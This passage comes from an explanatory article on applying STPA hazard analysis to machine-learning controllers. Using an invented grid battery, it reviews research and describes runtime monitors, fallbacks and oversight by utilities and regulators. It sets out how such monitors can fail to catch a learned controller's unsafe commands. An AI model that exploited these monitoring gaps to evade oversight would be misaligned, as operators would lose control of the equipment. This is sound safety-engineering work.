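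In this scenario the staff have an outdated process model, and so does the supplier, whose tests used the same summer data as the training. Most of the remedies are outside the program. The supplier can test every version on a fixed set of winter evenings, tell the control room before each release, and keep the old version ready to restore. Rismani and colleagues argue that analysts can use STPA to track such changes if they update the control diagram, recording new outputs as changed control actions and new weights as a changed process model. They did not follow a system through an update to see whether analysts would do this.

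### Adding the developers to the analysis

Few published analyses have included the retraining loop. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for work that combined STPA or STAMP with machine learning or autonomous robots. They found 144 papers and kept the 31 that treated the two subjects together. Only two of these modelled how developers built the system as well as how it ran. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and the others included ships, drones, cranes and a smart television, but no power grid, water system or cooling plant.

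DeepSTPA, the extension by Qi and colleagues, has two parts. The first adds control loops for the four stages of a model's life: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. For reinforcement learning, building a simulator and writing the reward replace data preparation. Developers appear as controllers at each stage, and analysts can trace a problem in operation back to the stage that caused it. The second part adds four labels for faulty development decisions ("wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed") under the type of unsafe control action in which giving the command causes the hazard.

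They tried this on a car's automatic emergency braking, controlled by a network trained with reinforcement learning. Two of the unsafe control actions they found were an incomplete reward function, where a developer overlooks a secondary goal, and a wrong setting for the training run. Their claim that the original STPA could not have identified these is too strong, because nothing in the handbook prevents analysts from drawing a developer as a controller, just as they draw managers and regulators. The survey does show that analysts rarely did this, which is a good reason to prompt them to do it.

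The other part of DeepSTPA treats each layer of the network as a step that analysts can examine. In the braking example, an early layer might summarise the input too coarsely and lose detail that matters on real roads. The network might also overestimate an action's future reward and so choose the wrong action. Qi and colleagues derive four safety requirements from the second problem, including more varied training data and a memory of past experiences that the program can replay during training.

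These results are less useful than ordinary STPA results. "The layer summarises too coarsely" has no context, so a test engineer cannot turn it into a situation to avoid. In the handbook's terms it is a cause and belongs in step 4. The requirements are standard advice for training any network of this type, and the one about replaying past experiences adds nothing because the training setup that Qi and colleagues describe already has a replay memory. They rate DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and STPA "partial" on finding hazards and causes, and rate DeepSTPA high on cost and difficulty. Those are their own judgements about one braking system, and they compared their diagram with one that other researchers had drawn.

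Rismani and colleagues came to a different conclusion about how much STPA needs to change. They applied the handbook's steps to three systems:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of a blood infection in premature babies;
- a reinforcement learning program, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop;
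- text-to-image models that artists use to draft storyboards for videos.

"From Silos to Systems: Process-Oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems" presents nine control diagrams, one for each of three system boundaries in three cases. The diagrams cover data collection and model building as well as the model's use. The paper reports that the concepts and steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis "readily apply" with a few adaptations, which it sets out in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

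Most of the adaptations concern step 1. Rismani and colleagues drew on published lists of the harms that AI systems cause, and their losses included privacy, a patient's comfort and autonomy, and the diversity of the images, as well as injury and damage. In step 3 they sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and communication failures. They had no trouble with step 4. Their one real difficulty was where to draw the system boundary, which should enclose things that the designers can control. Developers control the data and the structure of a network but not what the network learns, so a boundary around the model alone makes little sense.

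The infection warning shows why the diagram is worth drawing even for a simple model. The alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a command and the model controls the doctors. Similarly, whether a learned demand forecast is feedback or a command to a grid operator depends on the operator's procedures.

The evidence behind "readily apply" is modest. The lead author carried out all three analyses, her co-authors and some subject experts checked them, and four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. Nobody compared the results with those of another method or with harms that later occurred. The regression model is also easy to interpret, because anyone can read how much weight it gives each measurement. The insulin program most closely matches the battery because it acts on its own, but Rismani and colleagues mostly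 examined the decisions around it and did not try to explain its doses.

### Testing the program one phase at a time

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) think the control diagram is the part that fails, because a neural network does not divide into modules that analysts can draw. They also argue that checking every command in every situation at once would take too much computing. They keep step 1 and replace the diagram with the phases of the mission. For each phase, they run the trained program in a simulator under growing disturbances, such as noisy sensors, slow motors or wind, and record when it fails. They use the failures to decide what to change in the reward or the training schedule, then repeat the cycle.

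Their example is a simulated drone that delivers packages through a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and violating that distance is the first hazard on their list. They trained it for 20 million steps and divided its mission into take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. In the obstacle phase the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. The success rate fell as the wind rose:

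| Wind speed (metres per second) | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three, in still air, lowered the rate to 90%.

These results are a measured example of distribution shift. They are a useful guide to where the drone becomes unreliable, and an engineer could turn them into a rule against flying in strong wind. But they are rough, because Senczyszyn and colleagues recorded 20 runs for each set of trajectories they show and do not give the number of runs behind the wind table. A drone that failed on one run in ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

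The column for still air has a more serious problem. In some of the runs that Senczyszyn and colleagues counted as successes, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, which they had defined as a hazard. Yet they conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training and in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. An STPA analyst would have to reject that conclusion, because a hazard is a state to prevent whether or not a crash follows. They responded by adding a penalty for flying too close and extra training at each wind level, but they have not published results for the retrained drone. They ran all the tests in simulation.

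An engineer could test the battery in a similar way by dividing the day into afternoon, evening peak and night, and varying when the peak starts and how long it lasts. That would catch the program that keeps too little energy for a three-hour peak. It would not show that the control room has no reading of the stored energy, or that the supplier can change the program without telling anyone. Those gaps appear in the control diagram, which RL-STPA leaves out.

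### Assuming the program could do anything

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the strongest test so far of STPA on a neural network. It covers the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that US Air Force testers first flew under the control of machine-learning programs in July 2023. The programs had learned to fly in simulation, and a separate project had developed the aircraft. Ryan Bowers works in the squadron that ran the tests, and John Thomas co-wrote the handbook.

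They did not try to work out how the network chose its commands. They treated it as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether everything around it could cope. The aircraft already had several safeguards. One clipped each command to a permitted range, another switched the program off if speed or altitude went out of bounds, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any moment. Three working sessions, lasting four, five and two days, found gaps in these:

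- The limiter checked each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones. It would pass a dangerous combination of permitted commands, or a series that made the aircraft swing more and more widely.
- Testers could not easily change the limits at which the program switched off, so they could not test that mechanism without flying up to the aircraft's real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication that the program was in control. A display of "autonomy mode" did not always mean that it was.

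The abstract of their original 2023 paper, printed in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, adds a fourth finding, that a scripted manoeuvre meant to hand the aircraft safely from the program to a person introduced new risks. According to the abstract, the analysis took place after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments and before the flight test, so those assessments had missed or accepted these gaps. Any fresh team with eleven days might have found some of them, so this doesn't show that STPA is better than another method would have been.

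A safeguard that checked the battery's commands one at a time would have much the same weakness as the limiter. It would pass every command to discharge at 2 MW because each is within the battery's rating, and only the whole series from 4:06 to 6:00 is dangerous.

Safeguards are also controllers and can issue unsafe commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software with machine-learning parts, gives the example of an automatic check that suppresses a model's correct answers. For the battery, a check that blocks discharging whenever stored energy is low could block it during the peak, when the network needs it most.

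### How much of STPA survives a black box

Step 3 changes little, because an unsafe control action is defined by a controller, a command and a context, and none of these depends on how the controller makes its choice. Bowers and Thomas could list the network's commands (roll rate, load on the wings, throttle) without examining its internals. Senczyszyn and colleagues found the step harder partly because they took "obstacle avoidance" as the command, when it is a behaviour made up of many commands to the motors. Their four entries therefore come close to restating the hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues are right that the contexts multiply when a controller adjusts several things continuously. Analysts can shorten the list by grouping situations, and they need to include the history in the context where it matters, as in "when the battery has been discharging since four o'clock".

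Analysts lose more in Step 4. Bowers and Thomas explain the step with an automated aircraft that abandons a landing when it has too little fuel to try again. In a conventional program, analysts can establish that the software's process model shows too strong a crosswind, and that its rule is to abandon the landing at once in that case. They can also see that the software estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways motion at altitude, because it receives no information about the wind on the ground. With a neural network, they could still notice the missing feedback, but they could not look up the rule or the process model.

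Because the controller is a black box, analysts cannot see how it interprets its readings or explain why it gives a dangerous command when it has the right information. They would still find a silent meter, a delayed command or a battery in maintenance mode as before. To investigate the unexplained commands, they can ask why a developer would produce a program that behaves this way, which leads back to the reward and the training data. They can also run tests, which show when the program fails but, as Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge, give only statistical hints about why. Tests alone are not enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that assuring an autonomous control system by conventional testing may take hundreds of billions of hours.

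The claim that STPA needs few changes is well supported for finding dangerous commands and weak safeguards, but less so for explaining the program's own choices. The aircraft study is the best evidence for the claim, because its analysis found real gaps without explaining the network. DeepSTPA's layers are the most direct attempt to explain those choices, but so far they have produced mainly general advice about training.

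None of this evidence comes from water, energy or cooling. MIT's list of STAMP publications from January 2025 to January 2026 includes hospital software, high-speed trains and drone landings, but no learned controller for a utility. Researchers are building such controllers. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) use a data-driven method to choose which customers to cut off when an attacker destabilises a grid. They demonstrate it on a standard test network with 14 connection points and study whether the cuts stop the attack. An STPA would also examine when a cut is dangerous, for example when the customer is a hospital or the instability is a false alarm.

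Assuming that the program could do anything also has drawbacks. Because the aircraft's design was already fixed, Bowers and Thomas had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures, an approach they call heavy-handed. The assumption also works only if something outside the program can bring the system back to safety in time. A remote pilot can take over an aircraft in flight, but at six o'clock on a winter evening nobody can recover energy that the battery sold at five. Any limit on the program therefore has to take effect during the afternoon, while the transformer's meter still shows a load of 1 MW.

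## Turning the analysis into limits on a learned controller

Each type of unsafe control action becomes a rule with a fixed form. In the templates Thomas uses, a controller shall give a command in one condition, shall not give it in another, shall give it within so many seconds of an event, or shall stop giving it within so many seconds. For the battery, the second template gives the afternoon rule that the program shall not discharge if that would leave less energy than the evening peak needs. An engineer could add this rule to the code of a hand-written program, but training cannot guarantee that a learned program will follow it, so something outside the program has to enforce it.

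### Five ways to enforce a constraint

| Measure | On the battery | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | The program runs only when the forecast peak lasts no more than two hours and stays within 5 MW, as in its training | Noticing that conditions have left the range |
| Run-time monitor | A few lines of code block any sale that would use up the evening reserve | The load forecast and the reading of stored energy |
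| Fallback controller | A fixed rule holds the energy until six, then supplies whatever customers use above 4 MW | Working meters |
| Delay with notice | Each afternoon sale waits 15 minutes while the control room sees a message and can cancel it | Somebody reading the message |
| Better feedback | The control room's display shows the stored energy | Staff with the time and authority to act |

Restricting a learned controller to an operating range narrows the safety claim. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that self-driving cars have an easier task on motorways than on city streets. A developer can limit the safety claim to motorways, provided the car reliably detects when it has left one. The limits can come from the training record or from tests, like the wind limit that Senczyszyn and colleagues set for their drone. Bloomfield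 and Rushby also suggest dividing the range into narrow sets of conditions, each with its own simple monitor. The battery could have one reserve rule for winter weekdays and another for weeks when maintenance adds customers to the transformer.

A delay helps people use what they know only if they are paying attention. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes a monitoring dashboard for an app that recommends hiking trails. When the designers applied steps 3 and 4 of STPA to it, they judged their first version naive because nothing ensured that an operator checked it regularly or kept responding after too many alerts. A delay without notice, like the one in Google's program for cutting computing allowances, helps only if somebody happens to spot the problem in time.

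### A monitor for the battery

The monitor allows a command only if:

energy left afterwards ≥ (forecast load + margin − 4 MW) × 2 h

With a forecast of 5 MW and a margin of 0.5 MW, the reserve is:

(5 + 0.5 − 4) MW × 2 h = 3 MWh

Once the peak begins, the time remaining until eight o'clock replaces the two hours. A full battery holds 4 MWh, so the program can trade 1 MWh in the afternoon, compared with 2 MWh if there were no margin. At the afternoon and evening prices used earlier, the owner's income on an ordinary day falls from €1,000 to:

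1 × €300 + 3 × €200 = €900

The margin therefore costs the owner €100 a day, or €300 on a day when the afternoon price reaches €500. It benefits the people on the network by keeping the transformer within its limit even if customers use 5.5 MW.

The monitor limits the stored energy rather than the transformer's load because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, a system can satisfy every constraint now and still be certain to break one later. Their example is an aircraft at exactly the minimum distance from another but closing too fast to stop. The same is true of the battery at 5:59 with 0.2 MWh left. A monitor therefore has to keep the system in states where a safe command still exists.

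Monitors also differ in what they do with a bad command. Suppose the battery holds 3.1 MWh and the program asks to discharge at 2 MW for five minutes, which would leave 2.93 MWh. A switching monitor replaces the command with one prepared in advance, such as "stop". A latched monitor does the same and keeps control until some condition is met. A filtering monitor looks for the permitted command u closest to the requested one, by making (u_requested − u)² as small as possible. Here that is:

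(3.1 − 3) MWh ÷ 1/12 h = 1.2 MW

Hobbs and colleagues chose a filter because it interferes less and more smoothly. Their version also slows the system down before it reaches the limit. Let h be the spare energy, the amount stored above 3 MWh. The filter requires:

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises with h. If α(h) is 2h, with the 2 measured per hour, the battery may discharge at up to 2 MW with 1 MWh to spare, at 1 MW with 0.5 MWh to spare, and not at all with none.

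California already applies a rule of this form to batteries, whether or not a learned program runs them. According to *Ancillary Service State of Charge Constraint* (2022), a presentation by the state's grid operator, CAISO, a battery committed to supplying reserve power must hold enough energy to deliver it for 30 minutes. A 20 MW commitment therefore requires 10 MWh above the battery's minimum. A separate minimum-charge rule dates from 2021. CAISO's *Minimum state of charge extension* explains that the real-time market covers only about the next hour and mostly dispatches batteries on current prices, which is why the invented program sold at four o'clock.

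Owners have objected to the cost of such reserves. Battery operators in Texas strongly opposed a stored-energy rule, and according to Energy-Storage.news' *Revised ERCOT state-of-charge rules ‘an improvement’ but still impact availability* (2023), the company Gridmatic said that even the softened version would limit the services batteries could offer. California planned to compensate owners in some cases. Alderete's *Performance of batteries in CAISO during the 2022 heat wave* lists a tool that would let grid operators direct a battery's operation and pay for the sales it missed.

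### How the monitor can fail

Like any safeguard that issues commands, the monitor needs its own STPA. For the battery, steps 3 and 4 identify at least four problems.

**The monitor and the program use the same forecast.** If the forecast misses a cold front and predicts 4 MW, the monitor requires only (4 + 0.5 − 4) × 2 = 1 MWh and lets the program sell 3 MWh in the afternoon. Customers then use 5 MW, the battery is empty at seven, and the transformer is overloaded for an hour, even though the monitor's code is correct.

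Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes a monitor that tests each action of a learned grid controller in a fast simulation before allowing it. Malik calls the resulting safety independent of the controller's quality and training, which is fair as far as the controller is concerned, but the simulation still needs a load value. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) measures dependence on load information by training a controller, freezing it, and changing only the load information it receives. An engineer could run the same test on a monitor.

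The battery's monitor could ignore the forecast and always assume 5 MW on a winter evening. On a mild day when customers need only 4 MW, that would cost the owner €200. A second, independent forecast would be cheaper, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that no feasible amount of testing can show that two such systems fail independently, because some situations are hard for both.

**The reading of stored energy is wrong.** A battery's charge is an estimate, and Energy-Storage.news' *BESS asset operation in CAISO is complex* describes how temperature, ageing and imbalances between cells affect it. Alderete reports that in the 2022 heat wave, batteries following the grid's automatic balancing signal ran down faster than the dispatch software had projected. If the reading is 3 MWh but the battery holds only 2.6 MWh, it can still supply an ordinary evening, which needs 2 MWh. If customers also use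 5.5 MW, the battery runs out at 7:44, although the margin would have covered either error alone.

On the evening when heat pumps bring the peak forward to 5:30, the battery holds exactly 3 MWh and the program correctly requests a 1 MW discharge. The monitor blocks this because its rule reserves 3 MWh for 6:00, so the transformer carries 5 MW, above its limit, for half an hour. The rule needs an exception for any discharge that only brings the transformer's load down to its limit. With this exception, the 3 MWh lasts until the longer peak ends at 8:30.

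**The fallback overloads the network.** A fallback might recharge the battery at full power whenever the monitor detects a fault. At four o'clock customers are using 3 MW, so recharging at 2 MW puts 5 MW through the transformer. Leaving the battery idle is safe then, but not during the six o'clock peak. The fallback should limit charging to the transformer's spare capacity, which is 1 MW at four, and discharge during the peak to cover the excess. Both require knowing the customers' consumption, which the transformer's meter alone does not show.

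### An STPA of a monitored autopilot

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a neural network combined with a monitor, and describe their study as the first to do so. In the formation flight they planned, a filtering monitor changes any network command that would take the aircraft too close to the one it is following or out of the test area. A second monitor hands control to an onboard pilot if quantities such as speed or roll leave a set range, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

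The analysis covered the monitor's output as well as the network's, and produced requirements such as these:

| How the filtering monitor could cause a hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| It acts on a false position report | Check inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot if they are implausible |
| No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| It finishes its calculation too late | Find an answer within part of each control cycle |
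| The crew switch it off and on again when the aircraft is already too close or outside the area | Warn them before it restarts |
| The network sends no command | Use the network's last command, or hold the current manoeuvre if there is none |

As a result, Hobbs and colleagues added feedback to the design about the state of the network and the monitors, including an alert when the switch that selects between pilot and network receives no signal. They also found that the crew might enter new boundaries in flight that the aircraft could not respect from where it was. After some debate, they added a check to the crew's interface to warn them of the problem before the boundaries reach the monitor. If the monitor fails, it sends an error signal that automatically gives control to the pilot.

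The battery's monitor needs similar checks. If it restarts at five o'clock and finds 1.5 MWh in the battery, it can stop further sales and recharge at 1 MW. The battery will still hold only 2.5 MWh by six, so the monitor should alert the control room.

This was a design study for a hypothetical flight, and Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as early work. They did not set limits on how often the monitor may miss a dangerous command or interfere with a safe one. Many of their remedies end with the pilot taking over. The battery has no pilot, and control room staff may be busy, so its fallback has to work without help for longer.

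### Why a simple monitor should carry the safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without one is about even. The standard for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so showing by tests alone that a system meets it would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

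Airliners nevertheless meet the standard, because engineers also examine how the software works. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting another 10n hours without one. They can then start with a modest claim, such as 100,000 hours of safe operation in the first year, and extend it as experience accumulates. That first claim needs only 10,000 hours of tests. Nobody understands a neural network's weights well enough to justify such confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust the learned part as little as possible and base the safety claim on a monitor simple enough to examine in the conventional way.

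A battery does not need a failure rate as low as an airliner's. If the network operator accepted one overload in 2,000 winter evenings, a simulator could run that many evenings quickly. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the tests must fairly sample the conditions the system will meet, and that the future must resemble the past. A simulator built from three winters of data is a poor guide to a fourth winter with heat pumps, and each retrained version needs new tests. These problems are better reasons to give the battery a monitor than the 115,000 years that testing would take.

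One objection is that a simple rule cannot check every hazard. Another, from Senczyszyn and colleagues, is that monitors struggle with behaviour nobody foresaw at the design stage. Assuming that the program could do anything partly answers the second, because a reserve rule works whatever the program's reason for selling.

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a harder problem: a monitor can check only what it can perceive. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. During the last 5.6 seconds its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor relying on the same software would have made the same errors. A monitor with its own radar and an emergency brake is easy to verify, but it covers only some kinds of accident and brakes abruptly. They conclude that the two kinds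 of monitor should be used together. Nuclear plants similarly use an intermediate system to keep the plant within limits, so that the emergency shutdown, which is reliable but expensive, rarely has to act. On the local network, the monitor is the intermediate system and the transformer's protective equipment is the shutdown.

A learned controller is easier to limit in infrastructure than on a street full of pedestrians, because meters can measure many of the hazards, though not all. For example, if a learned program disconnects customers to stop an attack on the grid, a simple rule can prevent it from disconnecting hospitals, but no simple rule can determine whether the attack is real. The battery's reserve is an intermediate case. A meter gives the stored energy, but no instrument can measure at four o'clock what customers will use at six. The owner has to choose between a crude assumption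 that costs money and a forecast that nobody can fully guarantee.

A monitor is also useful to network operators because, if they trust it, they do not need to know how the controller works. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) notes in its section on power systems that operators may be unable to check every new controller, and that manufacturers may not want to reveal how theirs work. The *Roadmap* lists as an open problem how little information the operator and the company running the batteries can exchange while the monitor still works. In the battery example, the monitor needs both the operator's transformer meter readings and the owner's reading of stored energy.

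## Operators, suppliers and regulators as part of the control system

The battery's monitor depends on contracts, company procedures and laws to get the readings it needs from the network operator and the battery's owner. The people who write and enforce these are also part of the control structure. Leveson draws the structure's upper levels as two branches, one for developing a system and one for running it.

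She describes these controllers with three ordinary management terms. Responsibility is what a controller has to ensure. Authority is the set of control actions it may issue. Accountability means answering for the results, and it depends at least partly on feedback, because people can't hold a manager to account for results they never hear about.

At Moerdijk, control was weak at the levels above the control room. Managers left the restart instructions to operators who lacked the experience to write them, and no safety engineer reviewed the result. Managers also staffed the restart with people who did not have the qualifications listed in the company's own safety report. Dutch regulators expected companies to identify their own shortcomings, partly because the government had limited resources for inspection. They also let pass some behaviour that they might have treated as violations.

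*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI, using the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as its main example. Faulty sensors and badly designed automation contributed directly to the crashes. The US House of Representatives also found commercial pressure, wrong assumptions about pilots, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest, and excessive influence by Boeing over its own oversight. In control terms, the regulator had poor feedback because Boeing withheld information, and weak authority because Boeing could influence its decisions.

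### A utility that buys its forecast

Suppose the network operator, a utility, buys its forecast of the evening peak from a software supplier. The battery's monitor uses the forecast to calculate the reserve, and the control room staff use it to plan the evening. The levels above the equipment then look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | An accurate forecast | Retrain the model and release new versions | Reports the forecast's accuracy to the utility |
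| Control room staff | A transformer load within 4 MW | Replace the forecast with a fixed figure, give orders to the battery | Log each evening's events for the managers |
| Utility's managers | A suitable model and enough trained staff | Sign or end the contract, set the monitor's margin | Report incidents to the regulator |
| Regulator | Utilities that run their networks safely | Set rules, inspect, order a model out of use | Reports to the government |

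If the utility bought a model that dispatched the battery directly, the supplier's mistakes would affect the equipment sooner, but the same people would still oversee the model.

The supplier may run the model on its own servers, in which case it can install a new version without anybody at the utility noticing. Say the old version predicts the peak 0.3 MW too low every evening. The new one is only 0.2 MW too low on 355 evenings of the year, but 1 MW too low on the ten coldest. Its average error is:

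(355 × 0.2 + 10 × 1) MW ÷ 365 ≈ 0.22 MW

The supplier can truthfully report that the forecast has improved by about a quarter. But for a cold evening when customers use 5 MW, the old version predicted 4.7 MW and the monitor reserved 2.4 MWh, which was enough. The new version predicts 4 MW, so the monitor reserves too little and the battery is empty by seven, as happened with the missed cold front.

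Updates like this are a known risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, explains that training tends to reduce errors on common cases at the expense of rare ones. It recommends setting an accuracy target for each situation the system will meet and having a separate team collect its own test data. The utility could collect this data well because it has records of past cold evenings. It also needs the authority to refuse a version that fails the test.

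The utility can compare every forecast with the actual load, but the supplier learns of the errors only if the utility sends them. The supplier may know that the new version has already caused trouble at another utility, but the control structure above has no path for passing that information to this one.

Staff can switch off the forecast and fall back on a fixed assumption of 5 MW only if somebody has built that option into the monitor and allowed them to use it. On a mild day the fixed assumption costs the battery's owner €200, so the owner may object. Unless the contract specifies whose decision is final, the staff may wait for the supplier to act while the supplier waits for them. Leveson lists a similar diffusion of responsibility and authority among the causes of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

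Managers can weaken the safeguards without touching the model. Dobbe warns that AI systems tend to drift into riskier states, often under financial or political pressure. The monitor's 0.5 MW margin costs the owner €100 a day, and after two quiet winters the utility's managers might agree to cut it to 0.2 MW. Even with the old forecast, the reserve would then be:

(4.7 + 0.2 − 4) MW × 2 h = 1.8 MWh

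The battery would run out at 7:48, leaving the transformer overloaded for the last 12 minutes of the peak.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the United States and six other countries. Several of its recommendations add control actions or feedback to the structure above:

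| Recommendation | Path it creates | For the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts should give operators control over when AI features are on or off | Control action by the utility | Staff can return to the fixed 5 MW |
| Suppliers should disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice | Feedback from supplier to utility | The utility learns of cold-evening errors found elsewhere |
| Operators should set thresholds for returning to systems without AI | Control action with an agreed trigger | The monitor stops using a doubtful forecast |
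| Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs | Feedback to managers and investigators | Staff can see what the model predicted before an overload |

The agencies tell operators to watch for model changes that affect safety, but their list of what to demand from suppliers does not include advance notice of a new version or the right to refuse one. The utility would have to add both to its contract.

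If the utility stops using the forecast only after an error of more than 0.5 MW, it acts too late, because the first forecast that is 1 MW too low will already have emptied the battery. A threshold based on the weather would work better. The monitor could assume 5 MW whenever the coming evening is expected to be colder than any in the utility's tests.

The agencies point out that operators may not want suppliers to train on their operational data, which can reveal trade secrets or patterns of activity. Following this recommendation could weaken feedback, because a supplier without that data cannot learn that evening peaks have become longer. The National Academies' committee, by contrast, wants an "outer loop" in which developers collect new cases from a system in use and retrain it on them. The utility could probably satisfy both by sending only the forecast, the actual peak and the temperature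 for each day.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They acknowledge that a problem can escalate before operators notice, as when the battery's program sells the reserve in the afternoon, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. The National Academies note that many safety-critical fields expect a system to be shown, before it is used, to meet its safety requirements without human intervention.

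All of this advice is voluntary. A utility can ignore it, and no regulator receives a report on whether utilities have followed it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. High-risk uses include AI systems intended as safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must design such a system so that people can override or stop it, and must report serious incidents to a national authority. Users must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority. For the forecast, these duties would give the utility a control action (switching the model off) and feedback paths to the supplier and the regulator.

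These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already covers.

In the 2024 text, the duties apply to systems already on the market only after a significant change in their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A forecasting system that a private utility buys in 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, depending partly on whether retraining counts as a change in design.

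It is also unclear which parts of the battery example are safety components. The 2024 definition covers a component that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The monitor performs a safety function, but it is a few lines of ordinary code and may not count as AI. The forecast could be argued either way. The learned program trades the energy to earn money, and when it empties the battery before the peak it is doing what its owner asked, so it has not malfunctioned. The Act may therefore not cover the controller most likely to cause the overload. Leveson criticises methods that consider only failures for the same reason, since they miss hazards that arise when every component works as intended.

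The boundary may become clearer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* mentions that the amendment clarifies scope, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the European Commission's draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems.

Even a forecast that clearly counts as high-risk would leave some paths open under the 2024 text:

- **Updates.** The supplier must assess the system again after a substantial modification, but for infrastructure it carries out the assessment itself. Changes that it planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, and regular retraining could be one of them.
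- **Near misses.** Suppliers have to report incidents that lead to serious harm, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They would not have to report an evening on which the forecast was 1 MW too low and staff saved the transformer by other means. Even a blackout of one hour might not qualify.
- **Neighbours.** The duties connect the supplier, its customer and the authority. If the battery's owner is the customer for the trading program, the network operator has no guaranteed place in that chain, although its transformer is the one at risk.

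### Reliability rules for the grid

In North America, larger grid companies must also follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Two of its cybersecurity standards apply to learned models much as they do to other software. One requires companies to authorise and document software changes in their more important control systems, which gives a utility a say over any new version that runs on its own machines. The other requires companies to plan how suppliers will notify them of security incidents involving the products they buy.

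A supplier could retrain a model on its own servers and make it worse on cold evenings without triggering either standard, because the software on the utility's machines would be unchanged and there would have been no attack. The standards also apply mainly to the high-voltage network, so they would not normally cover a 4 MW transformer on a local network.

Technical standards, which become binding when a contract or law refers to them, so far offer limited help to a utility that wants stronger protection. The National Academies count power grid control and water treatment among safety-critical systems, but find that many current standards for such systems don't directly address machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it. CISA and its partners say that international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing. An international working group is drafting a specification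 for AI in safety functions, which the National Academies expect to influence later standards for industrial plants.

### Feedback from near misses

The National Academies' committee proposes an arrangement that neither the 2025 guidance nor the AI Act provides. Companies that run safety-critical systems with machine learning would regularly report accidents and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body for their field, as airlines and manufacturers do in aviation. The body would analyse the causes and publish the results, and a further process would require companies to fix systems already in use. On the local network, such a body could find that the same forecast had failed at three utilities, a pattern that no single utility could detect.

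The proposal is a sketch, and near misses are harder to define for a forecast than for an aircraft. Everyone involved notices when two planes pass too close, but an evening when the battery has 0.1 MWh left at eight o'clock looks normal. The regulator would have to set a threshold for reporting, such as less than 0.3 MWh in the battery at the end of a winter evening. If the threshold is too high, the regulator will receive hundreds of reports and have the same difficulty as the nuclear regulator had before Three Mile Island.

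US aviation regulators usually take part early in development, while car safety regulators more often get involved near the end. The committee would like manufacturers to demonstrate that a system is safe before its wide use, with a review like the one US agencies use for experiments on people. It accepts that some assumptions cannot be checked before deployment, such as whether the training data vary in all the ways future conditions will.

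Leveson recommends drawing warning signs for such assumptions from the hazard analysis itself. The process industry often uses leaks as a sign of growing risk, but leaks would not have revealed the danger at Moerdijk. Checking the assumption that the catalyst was harmless could have. The forecast relies on evenings resembling those in its training data. To check this, the utility could count customers' installed heat pumps each autumn and send the figure to the supplier and the regulator, giving the supplier time to retrain the model before the first cold evening.

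## Hazard analyses of smart grids and distributed energy

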